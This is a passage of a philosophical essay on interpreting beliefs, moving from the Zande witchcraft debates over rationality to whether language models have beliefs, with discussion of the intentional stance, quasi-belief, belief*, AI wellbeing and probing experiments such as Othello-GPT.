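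But the Azande answered the argument about clans rather than dismissing it as a misplaced question. Some said that a man's witchcraft substance could be "cool" and do nothing, and others that only a witch's very close relatives inherited it. People who answer an argument by denying one of its premises have usually seen that the conclusion would otherwise follow. Winch's approach also makes it hard to say what would count as a contradiction in a whole system of beliefs. The philosopher Ernest Gellner objected that such broad charity guarantees, before any fieldwork, that no society will be found to hold absurd beliefs. An anthropologist who practises it would also miss cases where an absurd belief is socially useful.

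### Lukes and Hollis: a bridgehead of shared beliefs

Lukes agreed that context can make sense of a strange remark. The Nuer, another people whom Evans-Pritchard studied, told him that a twin is a bird. They associated both twins and birds with Spirit, and the remark expressed a twin's special relationship to God. But Lukes thought some standards must be the same everywhere. If a people didn't distinguish truth from falsehood, a translator couldn't even agree with them on whether someone had correctly picked out a chicken. If they couldn't see that a statement and its denial can't both be true, they couldn't argue or draw inferences, and nobody would have grounds to attribute beliefs to them. He concluded that everyone with a language must generally follow these standards, although particular beliefs, or sets of beliefs, may violate them.

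Martin Hollis wanted to know how a translator can tell a strange belief from her own mistake. In *Reason and Ritual*, he describes some Yoruba who carry boxes covered with cowrie shells and apparently say that the boxes are their heads or souls. "Is that an interesting fact or a bad translation?" he asks. As French explains, Hollis and Lukes thought that a translator first needs a "bridgehead", a set of simple beliefs about observable things that she shares with the people she is studying, connected by ordinary logic. Without it, she couldn't begin to understand what they say about souls or witchcraft. Davidson's interpreter was building a bridgehead when she began with a sentence about rain.

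The Azande had the logic that a bridgehead requires. To consult their poison oracle, they gave poison to a chicken and took the answer from whether it lived or died. They then tested a second chicken, and the verdict was valid only if one bird died and the other survived. If both died or both lived, the Azande rejected the verdict as contradictory and needed a new test. So a general inability to recognise contradictions can't explain why they refused to draw the conclusion about clans.

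It doesn't follow that the Azande were consistent about witches. Lukes distinguishes illogical beliefs, false beliefs, and beliefs that people hold in a faulty way, for instance by protecting them against all evidence. By his standards the belief in witches is at least false. The Azande also protected it. *Understanding in Philosophical Anthropology* (1970) quotes Evans-Pritchard's observation that when an oracle failed, they explained the failure by another mystical notion. But the argument about clans is a question of logic, and philosophers disagree about whether the Azande made any mistake there.

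French reports that the philosophers Merrilee Salmon and Timm Triplett think the Azande did not reason irrationally. If a conclusion is unacceptable, at least one premise must be wrong, and the Azande rejected one. Mathematicians do the same when they disprove a statement by deriving an absurdity from it. Jennings objects that these were the answers of individuals, and that Zande society had no settled view about which premise to give up. He thinks people find contradictions unacceptable only when these cause trouble in practice. Hearing both that it is raining and that it isn't causes trouble because you can't both take an umbrella and leave it at home, but the Azande never faced such a choice about a whole clan.

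David Cooper proposed that the Azande used a different logic when they thought about witchcraft. In the three-valued logic of Jan Łukasiewicz, a statement can be true (1), false (0) or indeterminate (½). Cooper gave the value ½ to the premise that witchcraft substance is always hereditary, which removes the inconsistency, and took the Azande's indifference as a sign that they treated such statements as indeterminate. Salmon replied with the example "All Azande are witches, and not all Azande are witches". If p stands for "All Azande are witches", the rules of the logic are:

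v(not p) = 1 − v(p)
v(p and not p) = the smaller of v(p) and v(not p)

The sentence "p and not p" can have the value ½ only if p and its denial both do. But the Azande were sure that some of them weren't witches, because post-mortems had shown it. They could therefore be indifferent to a contradiction without regarding its parts as indeterminate.

### Sperber: believing what one only half understands

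All these replies assume that the Azande believed the premises in the same way they believed that chickens die. The French anthropologist Dan Sperber (1997), in *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs*, argues that people believe things in two ways. A person uses her intuitive beliefs freely as premises, without having to think about why she holds them. She holds a reflective belief because of another belief that supports it, such as that a trustworthy person said it or that someone has proved it. Sperber writes this as V(R), where R is the claim and V is whatever supports it.

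In Sperber's example, a boy called Bob hears at Sunday school that the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost are one. Bob trusts his teacher and will sincerely repeat the claim, although he has only the vaguest idea of what it would mean for the three to be one. He intuitively believes that his teacher said it and that it must be true, whatever it means. Sperber thinks that if Bob used the claim itself as a premise, he would risk reaching contradictions without noticing. On this view, a person who fails to draw the obvious conclusion from something he believes may be sensibly cautious.

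French finds the same caution among the Azande. They told Evans-Pritchard that witchcraft obviously kills people, but they could only guess how, and they suggested that an older man or a witch-doctor might know more. If they accepted the doctrine of inheritance on similar authority, without claiming to understand it fully, it would be reasonable not to extend it to the whole clan. Sperber's distinction also explains why they cared about a contradiction between the results from two chickens but not about the one over inheritance. French compares their attitude to that of people who use electricity every day but can say little about how it works.

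The distinction fits some Zande beliefs better than others. The Azande lived in scattered homesteads partly because they thought witchcraft was less dangerous at a distance, and they expected deaths to be avenged. They used the belief that witches harm their neighbours as freely as any belief about the weather. Only the rule that witchcraft is inherited looks half-understood, and the evidence for that is mostly that people did not draw all its consequences. An interpreter who calls a belief reflective whenever it causes problems has another way to excuse any belief. She needs separate signs that it is reflective, such as doubt in the speaker's voice or an appeal to someone who knows better.

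### Real contradictions and their causes

A contradiction in a people's beliefs may also survive for reasons that have little to do with how any individual reasons. When a Zande died, his family made magic to kill the witch responsible. Suppose a neighbour then died, and the oracle declared that the magic had killed him. The neighbour's family would blame his death on another witch and avenge it. The first family would then see his death as the just punishment of a witch, while the second would see it as the murder of an innocent man. But each family kept the name of its victim secret, so neither had to confront the contradiction. Only the princes heard about every case. When Evans-Pritchard asked one of them, Prince Gangura, how both accounts could be true, he smiled and admitted that all was not well with the system.

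This can happen without anyone reasoning badly. The system as a whole is inconsistent, and secrecy explains how it lasts. Epstein (2010), in *The Diviner and the Scientist*, argues that even systematic contradictions in a culture's beliefs may have an ordinary explanation, which is that people have limited time, memory and capacity to think (bounded rationality). Contradictions would then be poor evidence of a different standard of reason. He also separates reasoning from rationality, since it can be rational to believe what one sees or hears from others without inferring anything.

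*Zande Sorites* (2014) accepts that the Azande were irrational and adds that everyone else is too. A sorites paradox moves from a truth to an absurdity in many small steps. For example, if removing one grain never stops a heap of sand from being a heap, then a single grain must still be a heap. The argument about clans likewise moves from father to son, and each step looks safe. People everywhere accept the steps of such arguments and reject the conclusions. On this account, Evans-Pritchard understood the Azande so well because he shared this weakness. An interpreter who follows the principle of humanity can accept this, because she expects others to make the kinds of mistakes she makes.

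### Strange answers from language models

Browning and Theunissen (2026), in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, see the same puzzle in language models, which are impressive yet behave in ways that seem irrational. They argue that pragmatic, pluralist approaches from the social sciences help make sense of the models and show when it is appropriate to regard behaviour as irrational and better explained in non-rational terms. A pragmatist chooses the explanation that best serves the purpose at hand, and a pluralist accepts that different cases may need different kinds of explanation. Explanations by beliefs and desires are rational, whereas a non-rational explanation gives a cause that isn't a reason, as when a doctor attributes slurred speech to a stroke.

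Experiments in 2023 and 2024 found that language models often appear irrational. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023, revised 2025) says this is because people judge the models by measures that differ from their training goals, not because the models fail at those goals. It adds that systems that learn from human data can pick up human biases. Both points help to explain why models make odd mistakes, but neither is enough to show how a particular mistake should be interpreted. For example, nobody trained a model specifically to have consistent beliefs about bridges, so any contradiction in what it says about them could count as a mismatch between its training and the test.

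An interpreter has to decide whether a strange answer is irrational, as with a well-known chatbot error from 2025. That September, people noticed that ChatGPT and several other chatbots would say there was a seahorse emoji, although the standard emoji set had never included one. When asked to show it, a chatbot might print a tropical fish, say that this was wrong, try again with a horse, and continue like this for many lines.

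On a charitable reading, the chatbot had a false belief for understandable reasons. Many people mistakenly remember a seahorse emoji and have said so online, and a model that learned from their posts would have had evidence that it exists. To check this, an interpreter can ask whether the emoji exists and request only a yes or no, so that the chatbot doesn't have to print it. She can then ask about other nonexistent emoji that nobody claims to remember. If the chatbot gets those right, says yes to the seahorse and changes its answer when she shows it the official list, it is responding to evidence much as a person would.

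The chatbot's behaviour after the fifth wrong animal is harder to defend. By then its own attempts were evidence that the emoji didn't exist, and a chatbot that went on insisting that it did would seem irrational. But this criticism is fair only if the chatbot recognises such evidence in other cases, as the Azande did when two chickens gave conflicting answers. The interpreter could show it a transcript in which another chatbot repeatedly fails to print a seahorse, and ask what this suggests. If it concludes that the emoji probably doesn't exist, it can draw the inference it failed to draw from its own attempts. If it doesn't, she has less reason to think it was breaking a standard of its own.

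The fish may not need to be explained by a belief. A model prints an emoji by choosing tokens, and no sequence of tokens produces a seahorse emoji. If the model's activations represented a seahorse emoji until the last step, which then selected the closest available emoji, the fish was an output error and is not evidence of what the model took a seahorse to look like. The loop could have a similar cause, since a text in which someone has just printed the wrong picture is likely to continue with an apology and a new attempt. Researchers could test this by reading the activations just before the fish appears, and by changing them to see whether a different animal comes out. They could also ask for emoji that do exist, such as a whale or an octopus. If the chatbot prints these correctly every time, it has no general difficulty matching names to pictures.

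These readings can each be right about a different part of the conversation. "Yes, there is one" may express an ordinary false belief even if the fish is a slip, and only further tests would show whether the repeated attempts involve any reasoning. Whether the interpreter calls an answer a false belief or a slip affects the rest of her interpretation, because she has to fit a false belief in with the model's other beliefs but can leave out a slip. Dismissing awkward answers as slips is therefore easier, but if she always does so without independent evidence of a cause, the model's beliefs will look consistent however it behaves, and Gellner's objection will apply to her too.

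## Attributing beliefs from what a model says and does

Before an interpreter dismisses a wrong emoji as a slip, she needs a standard for when an explanation in terms of beliefs is good enough to keep. Daniel Dennett proposed one, which he called the intentional stance, that applies to anything that behaves, whether or not it has a brain.

### The intentional stance

*How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* (DeVita, 2026) quotes Dennett's 1987 instructions for interpreting a system. The interpreter first decides to treat the system as a rational agent, then works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want. Finally, the interpreter predicts that the system will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. The interpreter can then check whether the prediction was correct.

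Suppose the haulage firm lets an agent plan its routes. The agent has opened the council's file on the bridge, which gives a limit of 18 tonnes, and has been told to deliver on time without breaking any weight limit. An interpreter who takes the intentional stance assumes that the agent believes the limit is 18 tonnes and wants short, legal routes. She predicts that it will send a 17-tonne lorry over the bridge and a 25-tonne lorry the long way round. If she is right, she can also predict what it will do when the council lowers the limit to 16 tonnes. She can make these predictions without knowing anything about the model's weights or activations.

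Someone who thinks that beliefs are brain states, such as the historian Okafor, can also use this procedure. Interpretivism about belief adds that passing the test is enough to be a believer. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) quote Dennett's claim that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use three tests for whether an explanation by beliefs and desires predicts well: it has to be accurate, make predictions in a wide range of circumstances, and be easy to use. The explanation that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is easy to state but predicts almost nothing, because nobody can specify independently when an apple wants to fall. We can predict from a friend's desire for coffee that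 she will buy a cup, that she won't want more after drinking a lot of it, and that she may want another tomorrow. Atomic physics would in principle predict all this more accurately, but nobody could do the calculation.

Suppose someone tells a language model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks it to describe Lu. The model may answer that Lu is human, does research, holds office hours and reads French. Its training data and weights explain this answer, but no one could use them to predict the next one. It is much easier to predict the model's answers by supposing that it believes Lu is a French history professor and that it has some general beliefs about such people. Even if the model invents a post at Harvard for Lu, an interpreter can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. She would stop attributing beliefs about Lu to the model only if further questions produced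 wildly inconsistent answers. If its answers were that inconsistent on every subject, Lederman and Mahowald say, an interpretivist would conclude that the model had no beliefs at all.

### Models that coin names

Lederman and Mahowald also begin with names in their argument against a view they call bibliotechnism. They develop this view from the psychologist Alison Gopnik's comparison of language models to libraries and printing presses. On this view, models pass on what people have written and have no beliefs, desires or intentions of their own, so any meaning in their text must come from people.

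If a page saying "Shakespeare was born in 1564" blows into a photocopier, the copy still refers to Shakespeare, because it descends from words that someone wrote about him. A new sentence can also inherit its meaning. If a program swaps the names in sentences for other names in its data and prints "Plato was born in 1564", the sentence is false but meaningful, because the program took the words from people and reliably kept the structure of their sentences. Lederman and Mahowald think that language models do something similar on a larger scale, since they learn from intelligible text and produce intelligible text.

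A newly invented name can't get its reference this way, because nobody has used it for that thing before. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name and state true facts about the person under that name. It wrote that "Marion Starlight" was born in the eighteenth century, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the reaction that ended the Terror. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. They also describe a second task, without reporting a trial of it, in which a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts, which did not exist until the model drew them, and uses the names to describe the picture.

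According to a standard theory, a person who introduces a name must intend it to refer to something. If GPT-4 intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre, it meets this requirement. Anyone who denies that GPT-4 had this intention has to find it elsewhere, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four other sources. The people who rate answers during posttraining are an unlikely source, since a base model could probably do the task too. The developers' intentions don't seem to matter either. Two teams might build the same model, one to chat and the other to measure the probability of sentences, and it would be odd if only the first team's model produced names that refer. There might be no user, if a random text generator happened to produce the same prompt. Readers are the most promising source, but a theory based on what they can learn from a text would apply too widely. If a frog evolved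 to croak something like "rain" only on nights before rain, listeners could learn about the weather from it, but the frog wouldn't be speaking English.

A sceptic can still revise the theory of names, or say that "Marion Starlight" refers to nobody and only looks as though it does. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with the second option, and they present the names as evidence of belief, well short of proof. In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald add that this evidence should move anyone who has some confidence in interpretivism. Let I be interpretivism and B the claim that language models have beliefs. Then

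P(B) = P(B | I) × P(I) + P(B | not I) × P(not I)

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.3 in interpretivism. If the invented names raise her value for P(B | I) from 0.5 to 0.8 and change nothing else, her credence that models have beliefs rises by 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. A convinced interpretivist learns less from the names because she already knows of plenty of other model behaviour that beliefs explain well, such as solving maths word problems.

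### From talk to action

Beliefs are also supposed to guide what a believer does. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask separately whether language models represent the world internally and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They find strong evidence of internal representation, some of it from probes, but inconclusive evidence about action. An interpretivist cares most about action, because belief and desire are defined through it. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definitions, which they quote, come to this:

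- Someone believes that p if she tends to do what would get her what she wants, supposing that p is true and so are her other beliefs.
- Someone desires that p if she tends to do what would make p true, supposing that her beliefs are true.

A model could represent a bridge in perfect detail and still have no beliefs about it in this sense, if nothing it did was organised enough to count as pursuing a goal.

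Goldstein and Levinstein give two replies to the objection that a system that can only print text can't really act: some models already control robot arms, and a person who could act only through text would still have beliefs and desires. Their first evidence comes from games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. In experiments that Mei and colleagues published in 2024, an early version of ChatGPT tended to offer more as proposer if it had already played the responder. A later version, running on GPT-4, made the same offers either way, but as responder it tended to ask for less if it had already been the proposer.

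Goldstein and Levinstein think this suggests an ability to use game theory in dealing with others, but it is weak evidence of a plan. The first model may have learned what it is like to receive a low offer, but then it is unclear why the second, more capable model didn't adjust its offers too. An explanation by beliefs and desires would be more convincing if the experimenters had used it to predict which model would change and in which role.

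Coding agents provide better evidence. They break a large task into smaller ones, write and debug code across many files, run tests, and try something else when a plan fails. They often write a plan first and then follow it. A natural explanation is that the agent has beliefs about the state of the code and wants to give the user what she asked for. Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications: the user sets the goal, each session starts without memory of the last, and training may have produced a patchwork of prompt-dependent habits rather than a unified set of goals.

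The first of these seems the weakest, since a locksmith opens whichever door the customer asks him to, and nobody doubts that he wants to open it. The second depends on the product, because some agents now save notes and read them in later sessions. The third is harder to answer. It is related to the problem that a small change in a prompt can change what a model does, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the most serious threat to the whole idea. They leave the question of action open.

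According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue more directly that language models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions, rather than first checking the models against existing theories of belief. If the chatbot answered the haulage firm's question, it presumably took something to be true of the bridge, and if it suggested another road, it presumably took that road to be better. This argument is attractive because most people are surer that chatbots answer questions than they are of any theory of belief. But a ticket machine also answers questions, such as what a ticket to Leeds costs, in a sense that requires no beliefs. A critic will say that chatbots answer questions only in that sense, and this is hard to refute without something like Lederman and Mahowald's tests.

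### Thermostats and chess computers

The intentional stance seems to work on far too many things. It lets us say that a thermostat believes the room is cold and wants it warmer, that the chess computer Deep Blue knows how to play chess, and that a robot vacuum cleaner wants to find the dust in a flat. DeVita, who gives the last two examples, accepts that such explanations can account for what the machines do but thinks they are inaccurate, since Deep Blue might be processing data about positions without pondering anything.

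Dennett replies, according to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, that a system has beliefs only if attributing them explains it better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact would. A thermostat fails this test because anyone who knows that it switches the heating on below 19 degrees can predict everything it does, so attributing beliefs to it adds nothing. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, also fails. Lederman and Mahowald say that a person who became convinced, after chatting with ELIZA for an hour, that it had beliefs would be wrong. Treating it as a lookup table, which pairs inputs with stored replies, predicts its answers better than attributing beliefs does, and also predicts its blunders.

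Deep Blue is harder to exclude. Its human opponent couldn't work through its code during a game, so he did better by assuming that it had noticed a threat to its queen and wanted to win. By Dennett's standard, it seems to have had beliefs, at least about chess. Many interpretivists accept such conclusions. Lederman and Mahowald point out that on many theories of belief, including interpretivism, spiders and fish have beliefs, and that having beliefs doesn't make them clever.

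The reply also makes belief depend on how good the rival explanations are. If researchers found a simple mechanical way to predict what a language model will say, the model would apparently turn out to have no beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald don't expect researchers to find one, because the methods for studying a model's insides are complicated and don't make any conversation easy to predict. They add that neuroscience hasn't stopped anyone from explaining a friend's behaviour by what she wants. But a mechanical explanation that we can't use might be easy for a being that could do a model's arithmetic in its head. An interpretivist has to say whose abilities set the standard, and if ours do, whether something has beliefs depends partly on facts about us.

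### Borrowed psychology

DeVita's main objection is that words like "believe" imply a human psychology. When a New Yorker says that he knows the way to the Guggenheim Museum, a visitor attributes that knowledge to him and follows him. DeVita suggests that people evolved this habit to understand minds with a biology like their own, and that it misleads them when they apply it to a chatbot. Philosophers and psychologists mostly use "belief" for a mental state of beings with brains, and they still disagree about what that state is. Using the word for a chatbot suggests that it has the same kind of state.

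He would describe AI systems with what he calls cognitive graphs, which relate a query to the information a system can draw on and to its output:

K-state (like knowledge): query → information base → one answer
B-state (like belief): query → information base → answer + C
D-state (like desire): query → information base × ordering → top-ranked answer

C is the system's certainty, from 0 to 1. When asked what colour the sky is, a system in a K-state narrows the possibilities to the true one and reports that the sky is blue. In a B-state, it assigns probabilities to several shades of blue. In a D-state, it ranks the possible answers by how well they serve some goal, such as answering correctly, and returns the best one.

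DeVita leaves it to experimenters to find such states in real models. The graphs probably do not avoid interpretation, though, because someone has to decide that an output means that the sky is blue and that a number attached to it expresses certainty. DeVita himself says that a system is in one of these states only if it can be interpreted as handling information in roughly this way. The graphs also seem easier to satisfy than Dennett's test. A program that looks up train times would be in a K-state, because it takes a query, consults its data and returns one correct answer.

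Interpretivists can also deny that "belief" refers to a state of the brain. People often attributed beliefs to one another correctly even when they had mistaken ideas about human biology. Lederman and Mahowald find it plausible that aliens with entirely different insides could have beliefs if they behaved much as we do. But DeVita is right that the word can mislead. A user who hears that a chatbot believes her story may expect it to remember the story next week, or to worry about her. An interpreter who uses the word for a chatbot should therefore say which of the usual consequences of belief she is predicting.

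### The objection that a model only continues text

*Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) argues that whatever we ask a language model, we are really asking how a fragment of text might go on, given the statistics of human language. On this view, someone who asks "Is the bridge safe?" is asking which words are likely to come next. The essay adds that this remains true after developers have fine-tuned a model on human feedback.

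Millière and Buckner's warning against the redescription fallacy applies to the objection that models only predict text, and Goldstein and Levinstein add two replies. First, a system predicting the next word in a physics textbook will do better if it represents some physics, so representing the world may be a means to predicting text. Second, the objection may also apply to people, who learn a great deal by picking up statistical patterns. Lederman and Mahowald accept that models are statistical predictors. They say this description is true but hard to use, like a description of a friend in terms of atoms.

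The objection is stronger against some systems than others. *Talking About Large Language Models* distinguishes a bare model from an assistant such as ChatGPT that contains one. Some people who deny that a bare model has beliefs accept that the word "belief" fits better once the model has tools, a camera or a robot body, because the whole system can then compare what it says with how things are. If the haulage firm's agent can read a weighbridge and correct its records when a lorry is heavier than expected, the agent is a better candidate for having beliefs than the model inside it.

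### Quasi-belief and belief*

Two philosophers have suggested ways to explain what models do without settling whether they really have beliefs. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers says that a system has a "quasi-belief" that p if its behaviour is interpretable as believing that p, under an appropriate scheme of interpretation. Interpretivists use the same condition as a theory of belief, but Chalmers uses it only to define a new term and takes no position on whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. Quasi-beliefs can still explain behaviour in some of the ways that beliefs do. If a model quasi-believes that a certain solution would be the most helpful one, and quasi-desires to be as helpful as it can, then other things being equal it will give that solution.

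Chalmers argues that a core of consistency is enough to interpret a model as having quasi-beliefs, and that models lack quasi-beliefs in areas where they are too inconsistent. This is a good answer to the objection that models are too erratic to have any quasi-beliefs at all. But a model that is consistent about the capital of France may still be erratic about weight limits, so the haulage firm has to test the area it cares about.

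DeVita finds explanations by quasi-beliefs hollow and thinks they could miss rich states that models have and people don't. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA could count as quasi-desiring to know more about the person it talks to, although the difference between ELIZA and a modern model doesn't feel like a matter of degree. Chalmers could exclude ELIZA by requiring, as Dennett does, that an appropriate scheme do better than simpler explanations. Congdon also thinks philosophers will eventually have to determine whether a model has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. The definition of quasi-belief leaves that question open, which is easy to forget. Someone who says that models have "only quasi-beliefs" is claiming that they lack real ones, and needs an argument for that.

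Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, reaches a similar place from a different theory. He holds that what someone believes depends on how they are disposed to act, think and feel, and doesn't depend on their inner machinery. To believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so if asked, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted at the sight of them, to think less of a friend's taste on seeing him in a pair, and so on. Some of these dispositions involve conscious experience, so a system without consciousness could at best be an in-between case. Schwitzgebel therefore defines belief*, with an asterisk, which leaves consciousness out. A language model believes* that P if:

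- it consistently says P, or something equivalent, when someone asks about P directly;
- it often says P when P is relevant to something else it is writing;
- it rarely denies P or what plainly follows from it, and rarely claims not to know;
- it commonly combines P with its other beliefs* to draw obvious conclusions that matter to what it writes next;
- these dispositions stay fairly stable unless it meets new evidence against P.

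In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, then said the element must have atomic number 27, "which is iron", then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. ChatGPT 4.5 was inconsistent about whether it preferred waffles or eggs. He judged that models of that time did not generally meet his conditions, though they came close enough on common knowledge such as the capital of France. Those models are now well out of date and he expected rapid change, so his verdict is weak evidence about current ones. His conditions are still useful because anyone can apply them to a new model, one proposition at a time.

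Schwitzgebel expects people to drop the asterisk from "belief*". He imagines a robot nursing assistant that left some pills in a drawer yesterday. Someone moves them while the robot is out of the room. At pill time it goes to the drawer, finds it empty, says the pills are supposed to be there and asks whether somebody moved them. Almost anyone watching would say without hesitation that the robot believed the pills were in the drawer. If such robots become common, he thinks, "belief" will come to mean what "belief*" means now, and asking whether robots really believe will seem like a philosopher's quibble.

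### Does interpretation make a belief real?

Curry (2023), in *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism*, argues that a theory like Schwitzgebel's already depends on interpreters. Calling dungarees hideous, refusing to wear them and thinking less of a friend who does are different things to do, and something has to make the tendencies to do them a single belief. If one inner state causes them all, that state is the belief and the behaviour is only a sign of it. If no such state is needed, Curry thinks only people's shared model of how a believer behaves can group the tendencies together. He compares this to a peach, which is nutritious only because some creatures can digest it. Without those creatures, the peach would contain the same chemicals, but there would be no reason to call them nutrients. He thinks beliefs likewise exist only in relation to interpreters' models, and are no less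 real for that.

Bruno Mölder also holds that interpretation makes something a belief, but he doesn't require anyone to have done the interpreting. In *Belief: Minimal Non-Realism and the Constitutive Role of Interpretation*, he says that having a belief consists in its being "canonically ascribable". An ascription is canonical if it fits together all the relevant information, including the subject's behaviour, surroundings, background and other mental states, and would need no revision if someone made it. This allows for mistaken ascriptions without requiring an interpreter who knows everything. For example, if a user is sure after one evening that ELIZA likes her, a few more conversations would overturn that ascription.

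According to Mölder, no rule identifies beliefs in the way that a definition identifies boulders. Geologists have agreed that a boulder is a rock more than 25.6 centimetres across, so anyone with a tape measure can find one. To identify a belief, someone has to judge in each case how the evidence fits together. This view may be too pessimistic about language models, since Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief* come fairly close to a checklist. But a tester would still have to judge what counts as consistent enough and which conclusions are obvious.

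On either view, once the best interpretation attributes a belief to the chatbot, there is no further fact about whether the belief is real. On Curry's version, the correct attribution can also differ between interpreters, as it did between the parishioner's priest and her deacon. Philosophers who think that a belief is a stored representation will find this absurd. They can use Chalmers's distinction between belief and quasi-belief, which is of little use to Curry and Mölder.

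### What follows for moral status

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents, which are language models connected to files that record observations, goals and plans, may already have desires and therefore lives that can go well or badly. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues described in 2023. Each inhabitant records its observations in English, uses a language model to pick out the important memories, and plans its day accordingly. One started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met all the other residents, invited them, asked what they would like to do at the party and used their replies in its planning. An interpreter would struggle to explain what these conversations had in common without attributing that goal to it.

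Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then combine theories of belief and desire with theories of wellbeing. According to one leading theory, things go well for someone to the extent that her desires are satisfied, so if the agent in Smallville wanted a party, a successful party was good for it. They also argue that a being can have wellbeing without being conscious. They don't claim to have proved that any AI system has wellbeing, but they think the uncertainty alone should make people reconsider how they treat such systems.

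Interpretivism supports only the first part of this argument, that the agent has beliefs and desires. Lederman and Mahowald emphasise that, on an interpretivist view, a model can have both without being conscious or sentient. On some other theories, desiring something means being disposed to feel pleasure when one seems to have it, so a system that feels nothing has no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that a person could want to do her duty without taking any pleasure in it. They add that if advanced aliens made contact, we could know that they had beliefs and desires without knowing whether they were conscious.

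These examples are good reasons to separate desire from consciousness, but they don't show that satisfying a desire is good for something that feels nothing. The more easily a system can qualify as having desires, the harder that claim is to accept. In Dennett's sense Deep Blue wanted to win, but few people would say that losing was bad for it. Goldstein and Levinstein agree that desires matter to whether something can be harmed, but allow that consciousness may also be necessary.

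## Reading beliefs from a model's internal states

An interpreter who takes the intentional stance can ignore a system's internals, but with a language model she can also examine them. Chalmers uses the term "computational interpretation" for working out a system's propositional attitudes from its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its surroundings. This is Lewis's problem about Karl with computational facts in place of physical ones. Researchers can collect nearly all of these computational facts for a language model.

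The list includes the system's surroundings because, on the most popular theories, what a state is about depends partly on what the system is connected to. Suppose two counties run identical chatbots, and each county has a Mill Bridge. When both chatbots answer that Mill Bridge is safe, their activations may be identical even though the answers are about different bridges. An interpreter who doesn't know which county a chatbot is in can still use a description such as "the bridge of that name around here". Chalmers thinks that such descriptions usually explain a system's behaviour almost as well.

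### What a record of a model's thoughts would contain

Chalmers wants researchers to build a thought log, a running list of a system's attitudes. In his example, the log of a chess program shows that it has the goal of winning, has a credence of 0.8 that moving its queen to f8 will win, adopts that move as a goal and makes it. A log for the haulage firm's agent might read:

- Goal: reach the quarry by six without breaking a weight limit.
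- Judgement (credence 0.97): the limit on the bridge is 18 tonnes.
- Judgement (credence 0.99): this lorry weighs 25 tonnes.
- Goal: send this lorry by the long road.
- Action: send this lorry by the long road.

Each entry in a log of an agent's thinking needs both a proposition and an attitude. If an interpreter knew only that the concepts "bridge" and "collapse" were active, she couldn't tell whether the agent was representing that the bridge would collapse or that it wouldn't. Even if she knew the proposition, she would still need to know whether the agent believed it, wanted it to be true, or was only supposing it in order to plan a detour. No log could be complete, because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at the time, or the most important ones.

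Filling in the log requires a theory of what makes a state about one thing rather than another. Many theories rely on information, use or both. According to the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions, such as those of training. For example, some neurons in the visual system represent edges at a certain angle because they fire when such edges are present. According to the use principle, a state represents X if it drives further processing and behaviour directed at X. If strengthening a state makes a system talk about cats or look for them, that is evidence that the state represents cats.

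Few philosophers think either principle, information or use, is enough alone. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition and democracy. Use works better for those, but often leaves several interpretations possible. Researchers can test for information in a language model with probes, and for use by changing the model's activations and seeing what happens to its output.

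### A board inside a list of moves

The best-known experiment to combine the two tests uses the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move has to trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which colour is on each square.

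Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model to predict the next move in Othello. Its training data consisted only of move lists from 20 million randomly generated legal games, written with 60 tokens, one for each square a player can choose. The model was not given the rules or told that there was a board. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it hadn't memorised the games, the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The error rate on unseen games rose only to 0.02%.

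The researchers then trained probes to say whether each square was empty, black or white. A probe sees only the 512 activations at one layer of the model, never the moves. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

p(empty, black, white) = softmax(Wx)

Here x is the list of activations, W is the table of learned weights, and softmax turns the three totals into probabilities. Linear probes were wrong about more than 20% of squares at every layer. Nonlinear probes, which have an extra layer of their own, made far fewer errors, and the best was wrong about only 1.7% of squares.

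A nonlinear probe is powerful enough that it might compute the board state itself from traces of the moves left in the activations. To test this, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on a copy of the model with random weights, whose activations also preserve some information about the moves. Those probes misclassified 26% of squares, so the trained model must do most of the computation needed to track the board.

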